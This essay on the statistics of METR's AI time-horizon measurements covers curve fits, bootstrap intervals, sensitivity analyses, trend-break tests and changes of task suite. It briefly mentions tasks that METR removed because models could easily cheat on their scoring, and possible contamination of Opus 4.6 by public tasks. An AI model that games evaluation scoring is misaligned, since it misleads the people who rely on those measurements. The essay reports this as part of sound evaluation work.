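Commenters also tested whether the trend depended on the logistic curve. A METR researcher replaced the curve with a straight-line relationship between success and the logarithm of task length, and the horizons still grew exponentially, though some had huge error bars. Another commenter assumed no overall curve and estimated the success rate separately around each task length, which gave a similar trend with somewhat wider intervals. The post's author replied that the logistic fit now seemed unimportant.

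The author had also suspected that success falls with task length only because of the tiny tasks. When someone reran the analysis without them, each doubling of length lowered the average success rate by 7.6 percentage points, compared with 7.2 with all the tasks. $R^2$, the share of the variation that task length explains, dropped from 0.83 to 0.51. Some drop is normal when the range of lengths shrinks, because differences between tasks of similar length then make up more of the variation.

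The logarithmic scale is still a choice. Steady gains in accuracy become exponential growth in the horizon because METR's task lengths span many doublings. A model with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as useful. One of METR's researchers guessed in the comments that on tasks much longer than the horizon, doubling it might speed up a person's work by a factor of only about 1.2.

Fitting a different curve also can't resolve the post's complaint about gaming. The topics of METR's longer tasks are public, and many of the tasks that take people 1.5 to 3.5 hours are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises. Developers already train models for such work, which could steepen the trend line without an equal gain on other kinds of work, even if no developer has METR's graph in mind.

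What the evaluator plots matters much more than the curve. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, uses METR's data to find the task length up to which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The geometry can explain a gap this large. If $\beta_M$ is the slope of the model's success curve and $\beta_H$ the slope of the human one, each doubling of the model's 50% horizon moves the point where the curves cross by

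$$\frac{\beta_M}{\beta_M - \beta_H}$$

doublings. With a human slope 70% as steep as the model's, that is 3.3 doublings. The result also becomes very sensitive to errors in either slope when the two are close, so the 50% horizon is the better basis for a trend line.

### What the interval covers

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a bootstrap, a method that resamples the data to imitate the chance variation in sampling. A program draws at random 79 times from TH1.1's 79 task families, so some families come up more than once and others not at all. In the same way, it resamples the tasks within each chosen family and the runs within each chosen task. It then fits the curve and records the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval. Reproducing METR's full analysis takes about 300,000 curve fits, mostly for the bootstrap.

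Any given family is missing from about 37% of the draws. If a model fails only a few very long tasks, many draws will leave out most of those failures and the fitted horizon will rise sharply, which is why the upper end of the interval can be so far above the estimate. METR reduced this problem in January 2026 by raising the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

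Drawing whole families and tasks first matters because repeated runs of one task give similar results. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if the runs were independent, a model's runs on a task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. The actual figure was 83%. A bootstrap that drew single runs from one large pool would therefore make the interval much too narrow.

The interval reflects only how much the estimate could have changed if METR had drawn other tasks of the same kind, but it is still wide. On METR's original suite, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote in the January note that the true value could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5.

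Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because the same tasks tend to be hard for all models, and a draw with more hard tasks lowers all their scores together. Two models can therefore differ clearly even if their intervals overlap. METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model, so readers can't work out the uncertainty of a difference from the published intervals. An evaluator who wants to claim that one model beats another should use the same draws for both and report an interval for the ratio of their horizons. Even then, Kwa sees little point in caring whether a model is just below the record or 10% or 20% above it.

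METR bootstraps the doubling time using the same three levels of resampling. The bootstrap treats the human time for each task as exact and fits a logistic curve in every draw. It also leaves out chance variation in which models were released when, the choice of period, and any difference between METR's tasks and real work. That last difference can be very large. In follow-up research, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on seeing the screen than for its software tasks.

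### How much the horizon depends on the analysis

In March 2026, Alexander Barry, a statistician, tested some of these omitted choices for METR, which had just fixed a fitting mistake that affected its estimates. Barry concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon. Few tasks were hard enough for it, so its estimate depended most on assumptions:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
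|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Every run on tasks under 15 minutes changed to a success | 9 hours |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Counterintuitively, better results on short tasks lower the horizon by three hours in the second row. This happens because the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail them. In the fit, a failure on a task with predicted success $p$ adds a penalty of $-\ln(1-p)$, which is 2.3 if the prediction was 90% and 6.9 if it was 99.9%. A flatter curve avoids the largest penalties. Because TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the far end of the curve, the flatter curve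 crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without the short-task failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

Barry tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the success rates. Among the reasonable ones, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. To compare the methods, Barry left out one family of tasks at a time and checked how well each method predicted the missing results. The curve with one slope for all models did best, which is a good reason to prefer its estimate of 8 hours 20 minutes to METR's 12 hours.

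About 15% of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench tasks. Removing the public tasks changed most models' horizons by only 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, which raises the possibility that it had seen some answers. It had done far better than Opus 4.5 on RE-Bench, with its success rate rising from 0% to 100% on one task and from 25% to 100% on another. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. RE-Bench tasks involve optimizing something, and Opus 4.6 is also strong on other tasks of that kind. Barry thought the drop mainly showed how much a handful of tasks can move a horizon.

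Noise in the human times worried Barry most. About 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times often rank that high because noise raised their times, so they are probably shorter than METR's figures suggest. These overestimates inflate the horizons of the best models.

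To estimate the effect, Barry added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extended the pattern backward to zero noise. This gave a 36% reduction in the horizon for Opus 4.6. The figure is rough because adding about as much noise as the data already contained sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. Barry could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A simpler check was to treat every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. That lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so a few wildly overestimated tasks cannot explain the long horizons.

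Barry concluded that reasonable choices mostly leave the horizon inside METR's interval, which ran from 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and that task selection is still the largest source of uncertainty. But nearly all the alternatives lowered the estimate, and the combination in the table's last row falls at the bottom of the interval. The lower half of the interval therefore deserves more weight than the upper half.

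The 80% horizon is even less certain. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so improving on very hard tasks can flatten the curve and lower a model's 80% horizon. Outside analyses disagree even about the direction of the error. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated an 80% horizon of 0.8 minutes for a randomly chosen task, compared with METR's 15 minutes. A Bayesian model by Barry gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. Barry suspected that the analyses differed because Moss had included tasks whose human times were only estimates, which made difficulty look more variable. An evaluator should be especially cautious about publishing a separate 80% trend.

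In their October 2026 paper, Nguyen and Fithian modified Barry's shared-slope curve with a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, so that difficulty could rise unevenly with human time. The new version predicted held-out results better on all 12 measures in the paper. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, where some of the new estimates fell outside METR's intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves were nearly the same.

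The paper does not dispute the exponential trend. It also estimates an ability score for each model, which has no natural unit, like a score on Epoch's index. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.996), and more closely than the paper's own horizon estimates did. METR's graph may therefore be a better measure of general software ability than of exact task lengths.

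That becomes a problem when a forecaster extends the line beyond 30 hours, where there are no tasks. If 100-hour tasks turn out to be barely harder for AI than 30-hour tasks, the horizon will jump while ability rises at its usual pace. If they are much harder, the horizon will seem to stall.

### Why slopes are sturdier than levels

Many of METR's debatable choices change every horizon by roughly the same factor, so they barely affect the slope. Averaging human times with the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean would make those times about 25% longer. METR also excludes failed human attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, although a failed six-hour attempt suggests that the task takes more than six hours.

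ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis included these failures and found horizons 28 to 47% longer. The difference between a 28% and a 47% increase is only a fifth of a doubling, too little to change the slope much on a line that rises by more than ten doublings. No variation in the reanalysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. Treating the human times as uncertain made the intervals for the horizons 14% wider.

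ErnestScribbler could not test for one error that would change the slope of the line. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the times for easy ones. Suppose the people who did the eight-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those who did the eight-minute tasks. The slower group would have needed 16 hours for the long tasks, so the true range of task lengths would be 120-fold instead of 60-fold. Models that advanced from the short tasks to the long ones would have made 6.9 doublings instead of 5.9, and the true doubling time would be 14% shorter than the published one.

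According to METR's page, the people who attempted software tasks had more experience than those who attempted machine-learning or cybersecurity tasks. It is not known whether experience also rose with task difficulty, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data.

Errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks affect the slope more when the trend covers a short period. In a January note, Kwa defends the long-run slope, a doubling every six to seven months, and the forecast that the horizon will reach one working month around 2030. The tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13 doublings, so if the estimates for the longest ones were wrong by a factor of two, the overall slope would change by less than a tenth. Kwa is less confident about the speed-up in 2025 because METR lacks human times for most of the longer tasks, a weakness Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing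 out. TH1.1 has human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

Much could depend on the other 26. By METR's figures, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 113 days. If overestimated task lengths had doubled the Opus 4.5 figure, the true doubling time would be 193 days, almost exactly the long-run rate, and the speed-up over that period would disappear. An error that large is unlikely, because Barry's simpler check, which treated the longest tasks as eight-hour tasks, lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%. If task lengths were underestimated, the speed-up was even greater. Timing people on more of the long tasks would reduce the uncertainty in both directions.

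## Judging whether a new result breaks the trend

A model that lands well above the trend line may be a one-off, or it may be the first sign of faster progress. Evaluators can't tell which on the day of its release, but they can from the next few models. These fall back toward the line after a one-off and climb further and further above it if the slope has changed. If a single advance has lifted every later model by the same amount, they stay a constant distance above the line.

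### The o3 case

OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025, 51 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon METR had put at 56 minutes. At a doubling time of 196 days, the horizon should have grown by a factor of $2^{51/196}$, or 1.20, to 67 minutes, but o3's was 94 minutes.

o3's result is 40% above the predicted 67 minutes, but this is weak evidence of a break in the trend. The 95% confidence interval for o3 ran from 48 to 165 minutes, which easily includes the prediction. The prediction is similarly uncertain because it starts from a single model whose own interval ran from 29 to 93 minutes. o3's lead is 0.49 doublings, with a standard error of 0.62 if the two measurement errors are independent. Chance alone would produce a lead at least that large more than one time in five.

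Both models took the same tasks, so their errors are partly shared, which makes the comparison more precise. But even with a correlation of 0.8, the lead is only 1.7 standard errors. Two points so close together are also almost useless for estimating the slope. A line through them alone would give a doubling time of 68 days and a horizon of more than 60 hours a year later.

A METR researcher nevertheless wrote at the time that o3 was above the long-term trend by a statistically significant margin. The researcher was comparing o3 with the line through all the earlier models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already above that line. The researcher did not show a calculation, but one can be reconstructed from the horizons in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which reproduces METR's data. (It gives a slightly different figure for o3, 91 minutes with an interval of 46 to 163.) A line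 through the 11 record-setting models from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a doubling time of 213 days, one day more than METR's published figure. It predicts 48 minutes for o3's release date, which is right at the bottom of o3's interval, so the claim was defensible, but only just.

It was also a narrower claim than it sounds. The interval around o3's score covers errors in measuring o3. Models also scatter around the line for reasons that have nothing to do with measurement, such as their size or the aims of their developers. GPT-3.5 was a full doubling below this line and GPT-4o was 0.8 doublings below it. To ask whether a new model is unusual, the evaluator needs a prediction interval, which allows for that scatter. If $s$ is the typical scatter of the $n$ earlier models, the standard error for a new model released at date $x$ is

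$$\text{SE}_{\text{new}} = s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}}$$

The 1 under the square root represents the new model's own scatter, and it remains no matter how many earlier models the evaluator has. For o3, the formula gives 0.55 doublings, which produces a 95% prediction interval of about 20 to 113 minutes. o3's result fell within that interval, so by this test it did not break the trend.

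### Reading several models together

The models that followed o3 were more informative. The table compares the record-setting models with the same line, which uses no data later than February 2025:

| Model | Release | Predicted by the line | Measured | Gap in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 32 min | 39 min | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 40 min | 56 min | 0.5 |
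| o3 | April 2025 | 48 min | 91 min | 0.9 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 63 min | 110 min | 0.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 69 min | 137 min | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 97 min | 162 min | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 98 min | 289 min | 1.6 |

The gaps (residuals) are all positive. Up to mid-November they look more like a jump than a new slope, since they stay between 0.7 and 1.0 from o3 onward. Claude Opus 4.5 was then much further above the trend, and was the first of these models to fall outside its own prediction interval, which had an upper limit of about 240 minutes. An evaluator using only the single-model test would therefore have reported a departure seven months later than the METR researcher did.

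If each model released after the fit were equally likely to land above or below the trend line, independently of the others, the chance of five in a row landing above it would be 1 in 32. The actual chance is somewhat higher, even if the trend hasn't changed. If the fitted line is slightly too low at its right-hand end, later models will all tend to land above it, and a list of only record-setting models favors those whose measurements happened to come out high.

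Changes in the test can also make a new result appear to break the trend. METR apparently let o3 use up to 16 million tokens on a task and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 2 million. A METR employee doubted that a higher limit would have helped Claude much, because its performance seemed to level off early, but said the choice of limit might be out of date. METR had also updated its tasks, so it ran o3 on the old version too to keep the trend graph comparable.

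### How METR's wording changed

In March 2025, METR said that progress might have sped up in 2024, but that this was hard to distinguish from noise. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post from early 2026, calls that suggestion "pretty speculative" because it rested on only six models. After o3, a METR researcher estimated in a comment that the recent doubling time was 3.5 months, and guessed that it would stay at three to four months for well-defined tasks, which developers can use directly in training. For more realistic work, the researcher expected the old seven-month doubling time to continue.

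By January 2026, METR had published a rate for the speed-up, a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023. Kwa still trusted the speed-up in 2025 less than the long-run slope. METR had changed its task suite at the same time, so the new rate was based partly on new tasks.

Readers of the forum post noticed that the 80% horizons followed a different pattern. To one reader, progress looked fast until o3 and then seemed to return to its earlier slope, with later models staying above the old line. Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon had drawn attention, was on a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 on the 80% graph. This pattern fits a jump better than a lasting change of slope, but it could also mean that noise had raised the recent 50% horizons, as some METR staff suspected.

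Developers were rapidly increasing reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practices tasks and a program rewards success, and this could also explain a temporary speed-up. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a forum discussion, points out that this growth must slow once reinforcement learning uses about as much computing power as the earlier stage of training. The speed-up would then move the long-run trend forward by less than a year. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* also predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 but expected a larger lasting effect. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, the horizon is about ten times longer than if it had doubled every seven months, which equals about two extra years of progress at the old rate.

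### Epoch AI's breakpoint

A more formal approach is to fit both a straight line and a line with one bend, then check whether the bend improves the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. Epoch AI did this with its Capabilities Index. It took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a record. It then tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend, excluding both ends of the series. For each date, it fitted two line segments that had to meet there, then chose the date with the smallest total squared error.

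The best-fitting date for the bend was April 8, 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 afward, an increase of 85%. The 90% intervals were wide: 6 to 11 points a year before the bend, 13 to 18 after it, and 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio between them. The date could have been from March 2023 to August 2024. The same kind of analysis of METR's time horizons gave a smaller speed-up of 40% in October 2024.

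A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared the two with criteria that charge for extra parameters:

$$\text{AIC} = n\ln\frac{\text{RSS}}{n} + 2k, \qquad \text{BIC} = n\ln\frac{\text{RSS}}{n} + k\ln n$$

Here $n$ is the number of models, RSS is the sum of the squared errors, and $k$ is the number of parameters, which is two for the straight line and four for the bent one. Lower AIC and BIC values are better. Adding the bend reduced the AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch AI translated these differences into odds of 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1 in favor of the bend, which is decent but far from overwhelming evidence.

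The program chose the date after seeing the data, which weakens the evidence for a bend. If Epoch AI had named April 8, 2024 in advance, its published figures would imply a p-value of about 0.007 for the change of slope, meaning that a steady trend would produce an equally good bend on that date about once in 140 tries. Picking the best of many dates gives the program more chances to find a bend in random scatter, so the true false-alarm rate is higher. It is far less than 5,000 times higher, because neighboring dates give almost the same fit. AIC and BIC count the date as one ordinary parameter here, which can still penalize the search too little.

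An evaluator can estimate the rate of false alarms directly by simulating many steady trends with realistic scatter. The evaluator runs the whole search for a bend on each trend and counts how often it finds a bend as convincing as the one in the real data. Epoch AI instead resampled the real data 2,000 times and found that the bent line scored better on AIC in 90% of samples and on BIC in about 80%. This shows that the result does not depend on one or two AI models. Resampling is a much weaker check for false alarms, though, because every sample comes from data that already contain the apparent bend.

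Epoch AI later published an erratum about how it had forced the two segments to meet. A reader had suggested fitting both at once, and the improved method moved the bend by one day. A larger limitation was that the analysis did not compare the bend with a smooth curve. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, which presents the method behind the index, says that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single breakpoint suggests.

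The apparent date of a change can also mislead. If a trend line's segments must meet, a sudden jump followed by a steeper slope can look like a bend several months earlier. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum post, found a similar bend in METR's data around February or March 2024. Because OpenAI did not release o1-preview, the first reasoning model, until September, the post argued that reasoning could not fully explain the change. However, a jump in September could have produced the earlier bend. Epoch AI's more recent lines, fitted separately to reasoning and non-reasoning models, are almost five points apart in September 2024, but cross in early February when extended backward. The post's other objection, that several models without built-in reasoning were also on the faster trend, is harder to dismiss.

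### Testing the speed-up on later data

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used a test that is harder to pass by adjusting a curve to past data. The researchers fitted eight curves to the early part of each series and checked how well each predicted the models that came next. They then added one more observation and repeated the process. They decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. The eight included smooth accelerating curves, which the earlier analysis had left out.

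They applied the test to four measures. On three of them (the Capabilities Index, METR's horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks), progress had clearly sped up since 2023. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit best, with a one-time jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for the reasoning models. Several smooth curves fit nearly as well, so the data could not determine the rate precisely. The idea of separating the reasoning models also came from looking at past results, so even this test was not completely free of hindsight.

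A straight line best fitted the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that developers had not concentrated on this kind of work, but added that it had only about a year of earlier data, too little to detect a break reliably. The three measures that did show a speed-up all cover programming or mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a general speed-up than it would be if they covered unrelated skills.

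More frequent releases can look like faster progress because they put more points on the steep part of the graph. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with daily values interpolated between record-setting models, a check worth copying, and the main conclusions held.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, put the model's ability to exploit software flaws about seven months ahead of trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Stating the lead in months was sensible for a single model because it shows the size of the departure without implying that later models will move further ahead of the trend.

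Anthropic also saw a departure from the trend in general ability. On AECI, its internal version of Epoch's index, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above a line through eight earlier Anthropic models. That line rose by 13.6 points a year, so the gap equaled about five months of progress. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out shortly afterward, was only 1.0 point above the same line.

Todd, an outside analyst, called Mythos "just a single data point" in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and suggested that an unusually large increase in training compute might have caused the jump. Such an increase would be hard to repeat. *Over eight months of progress in two*, another outside analysis, speculated that Mythos had used about $10^{27}$ operations in training, which is roughly what the industry's long-run trend would predict but could still be a lot for Anthropic. Leaked information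 about a new tier of models larger than Opus also suggested a large increase. If that increase caused the jump, progress might slow again as compute returned to trend.

According to the same analysis, Anthropic may optimize more for the benchmarks it uses internally, which would inflate its own index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class released in June, scored 162.5 on Epoch AI's public index, only half a point above the trend for its date. This supports the possibility only weakly, because Fable 5 came out two months after Mythos Preview and was itself one of the 13 models used to fit the trend.

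The Mythos result alone was not enough to tell whether the trend had jumped or its slope had become steeper. If Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled in October 2025, a frontier model released in early April would have been about 7 points above the old line, close to the 5.8 that Anthropic found. By October 2026, the two explanations would differ by roughly 8 points, enough to tell them apart if several later models were available.

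### METR's finding about Anthropic

METR had several later models, including unreleased ones, when it assessed Anthropic that autumn. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports the increase in the slope of AECI scores and says METR thought AI had probably driven much of it but lacked decisive evidence. Globaia, a website that summarizes the assessment, says METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's mainly because it includes the newer unreleased models.

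METR was right to treat the size of the speed-up separately from its cause, because a graph of scores can only help establish the size. It also disclosed that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

One rival explanation was faster growth in training compute, but METR said it was confident that this was not the cause. dprkay reads the assessment as also arguing against a jump with no change of slope. In dprkay's fit, which combines a jump with a steeper slope, the ratio of the slopes rises from 1.63 to 1.69 if the steeper slope starts ten weeks later. The delay gives researchers time to start using a new model and their work time to show up in the next one. Hiring is another possible cause. Two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned it, and one of them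 considered it the biggest factor.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running forum thread, offers a different explanation. It attributes the industry's 2024 speed-up to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic's break could be the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning arriving later. In that case, the steeper slope would not show that AI was accelerating AI research.

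Epoch AI's public scores are consistent with the timing. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. These rates are rough because they depend on just three models. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, eight months before the break, which is a difficulty for nostalgebraist's explanation unless there was a long delay between the first use of the technique and its use on a large scale. If the cause was a one-time change of method, Anthropic's slope should now stay constant or fall, whereas it should keep getting steeper if AI is speeding up its own development.

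### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The third departure of 2026 involved pretraining loss, a measure that needs no tasks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November, Pachocki published loss figures for OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed the measure as a common basis for safety standards.

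Two days later, writing for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two line segments to the data. The data covered 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. They plotted an unreleased OpenAI model as a hollow square and left it out of the fit.

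The ratio is less stable than its decimal place implies, because its denominator, the earlier slope, is close to zero and a small change in it has a large effect. With the later slope unchanged, an earlier slope of 0.039 would make the ratio 4, and one of 0.016 would make it 10. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, gives METR's estimate as roughly four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. The increase in the slope, 0.134 a year in the original fit, would have been a safer headline figure.

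The slow period may be the anomaly, rather than the new result. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and could apply two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity at once. On this account, the recent improvement in loss is catch-up, and the steep slope will not last. gw considered this the leading hypothesis and thought METR's post was wrong to leave it out. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that OpenAI's gains came almost entirely from later stages of training.

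Mowshowitz also mentions possible measurement problems. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the graph may not correct for that. The sample of held-out text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the graph's shape was an artifact. Anthropic's data offer a partial check. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR saw a speed-up there too, but a less distinct one. Anthropic's loss had also kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat, as one would expect if part of OpenAI's break was recovery from a problem of its own.

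No break appeared at that time in Epoch AI's index or in METR's own capability index. On December 5, three METR researchers proposed an explanation: models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, and improvements in that skill can raise benchmark scores without much change in pretraining loss. They published it on METR's *Notes* page, which describes its contents as "rough/unpolished research updates and speculation". Kaplan explains that benchmark scores and pretraining loss can diverge because loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Neither measure can therefore replace the other, and a break in one is a reason to check the other.

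### When a result falls below the trend

Results below the trend have received less attention. The clearest recent case is in Epoch AI's data of September 1, 2026. The record was still the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 scored in June. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, released in July, scored 161.1 and 161.6. By mid-August, the trend line had reached 164.5, two points above the record, or about seven weeks of progress at the trend's rate of 14 points a year. The accompanying text gives that rate but does not mention the shortfall.

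This was a reasonable decision, because two points are well within the usual scatter. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for mid-August ran from 161.2 to 169.9. But the interval was for the next frontier model, which by definition had to beat 162.5. Models that did not set a record had no effect on the trend line. Until the lower limit passed 162.5 in mid-September, a frontier model could score above the interval but not below it, so the method could not detect an unexpectedly weak model.

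The shortfall did not last. In November, Bogaart and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 was above trend. It was about six points above the extended line and close to the upper limit of the 90% prediction interval, which reached 174 in mid-November. Even if the trend hasn't changed, about one record-setting model in ten should fall outside that interval, so a model near the edge is notable but hardly proof of a faster rate.

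OpenAI's pretraining loss stayed flat for a much longer period, and outsiders saw the figures only after the loss had started falling quickly. METR's post then measured the speed-up against those slow years. If the post had assumed steady improvement as its baseline, the same data would first have shown a slowdown lasting years.

An evaluator that chooses in advance which releases to judge can treat results above and below the trend line alike by publishing how far each release falls from the line. It should also report how long the current record has stood, which was nine weeks for Epoch AI's index in mid-August.

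## Moving to a new set of tasks while keeping the trend comparable

When an evaluator replaces part of its task suite, unchanged models get new scores, and the trend line can move even if no new models have been released. METR has changed the task suite behind its time-horizon graph twice, moving from TH1 to TH1.1 in January 2026 and introducing TH2 in November. The January change is especially useful to study because METR published old and new figures for the same models, along with tests of what caused the differences.

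### What changed between TH1 and TH1.1

The original suite had 170 tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and changed 53, which left 228. The new tasks all came from HCAST, the collection that had supplied most of the original suite. They had passed METR's quality checks too late for the first version. METR mostly removed or changed tasks because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or models could easily cheat.

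Of the 53 changed tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new human time, and 13 got both. Changing only the human time takes little work, because the evaluator can keep the old runs and move the task along the horizontal axis. A task with a new definition is a different task, so its old runs no longer count. So 113 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 would have needed new runs even if nothing else had changed, and only 102, less than half, carried over unchanged from TH1.

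METR increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, because the best models were failing fewer and fewer of the existing ones. It has measured human times for only 5 of the 31, compared with 6 of the original 14, so the number with estimated times rose from 8 to 26. The extra tasks narrowed METR's confidence intervals, but the intervals don't account for errors in the estimated times. Cotra gave these estimated times as one reason not to take the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally.

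At the same time, METR switched its testing software from Vivaria, which it had built in 2023, to Inspect, a widely used open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 horizons. Some of the other 19 were no longer publicly available, and some had been too far from the frontier at release to affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold. METR ran the new tasks on o1-preview and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 before OpenAI withdrew those models, but it still used Vivaria for those runs. An evaluator that expects to change its task suite should run old models on draft tasks while the models are still available.

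### Separating the effect of the software from the effect of the tasks

A model's horizon could have changed because of the new tasks, the new software or luck in the new runs. To tell these apart, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both programs, and three of the five on the new tasks with both programs. For those three, the 50% horizons form a complete grid:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
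|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 6 min | 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | 116 min | 119 min |

o3's horizon rose by 27% from the first column to the last. Switching to Inspect lowered it by 17% on the old tasks but raised it by 3% on the new ones. Switching to the new tasks raised it by 23% with Vivaria and by 53% with Inspect. The size of each effect depends on which change comes first, so there is more than one way to divide the total between them. Averaging over the two orders gives an 8% reduction from the software and a 37% increase from the tasks, which fits METR's conclusion that the software accounted for a relatively small share of the changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon hardly changed.

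GPT-4o fits the conclusion less well. Its horizon fell by almost half, and the change of software seems to have contributed about as much as the change of tasks. METR rounded the new-task figures to whole minutes, so the exact split can't be calculated. The effect of the software matters because the two GPT-4 versions had the largest downward revisions. METR tested the March 2023 version with Vivaria, so Inspect can't have caused its drop. Inspect might have caused part of the drop for the November 2023 version, which was not among the models METR ran with both Vivaria and Inspect.

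Comparing horizons is also an insensitive way to detect an effect of the software. On the old tasks, the switch to Inspect raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 to 164 minutes and lowered Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 to 270. Both new figures are well inside the old confidence intervals, but those intervals mainly reflect which tasks happened to be in the suite, and here the tasks were the same. METR therefore used a paired t-test. For each task, it subtracted the model's success rate with one program from its success rate with the other, then checked whether the average difference was too large to be chance:

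$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

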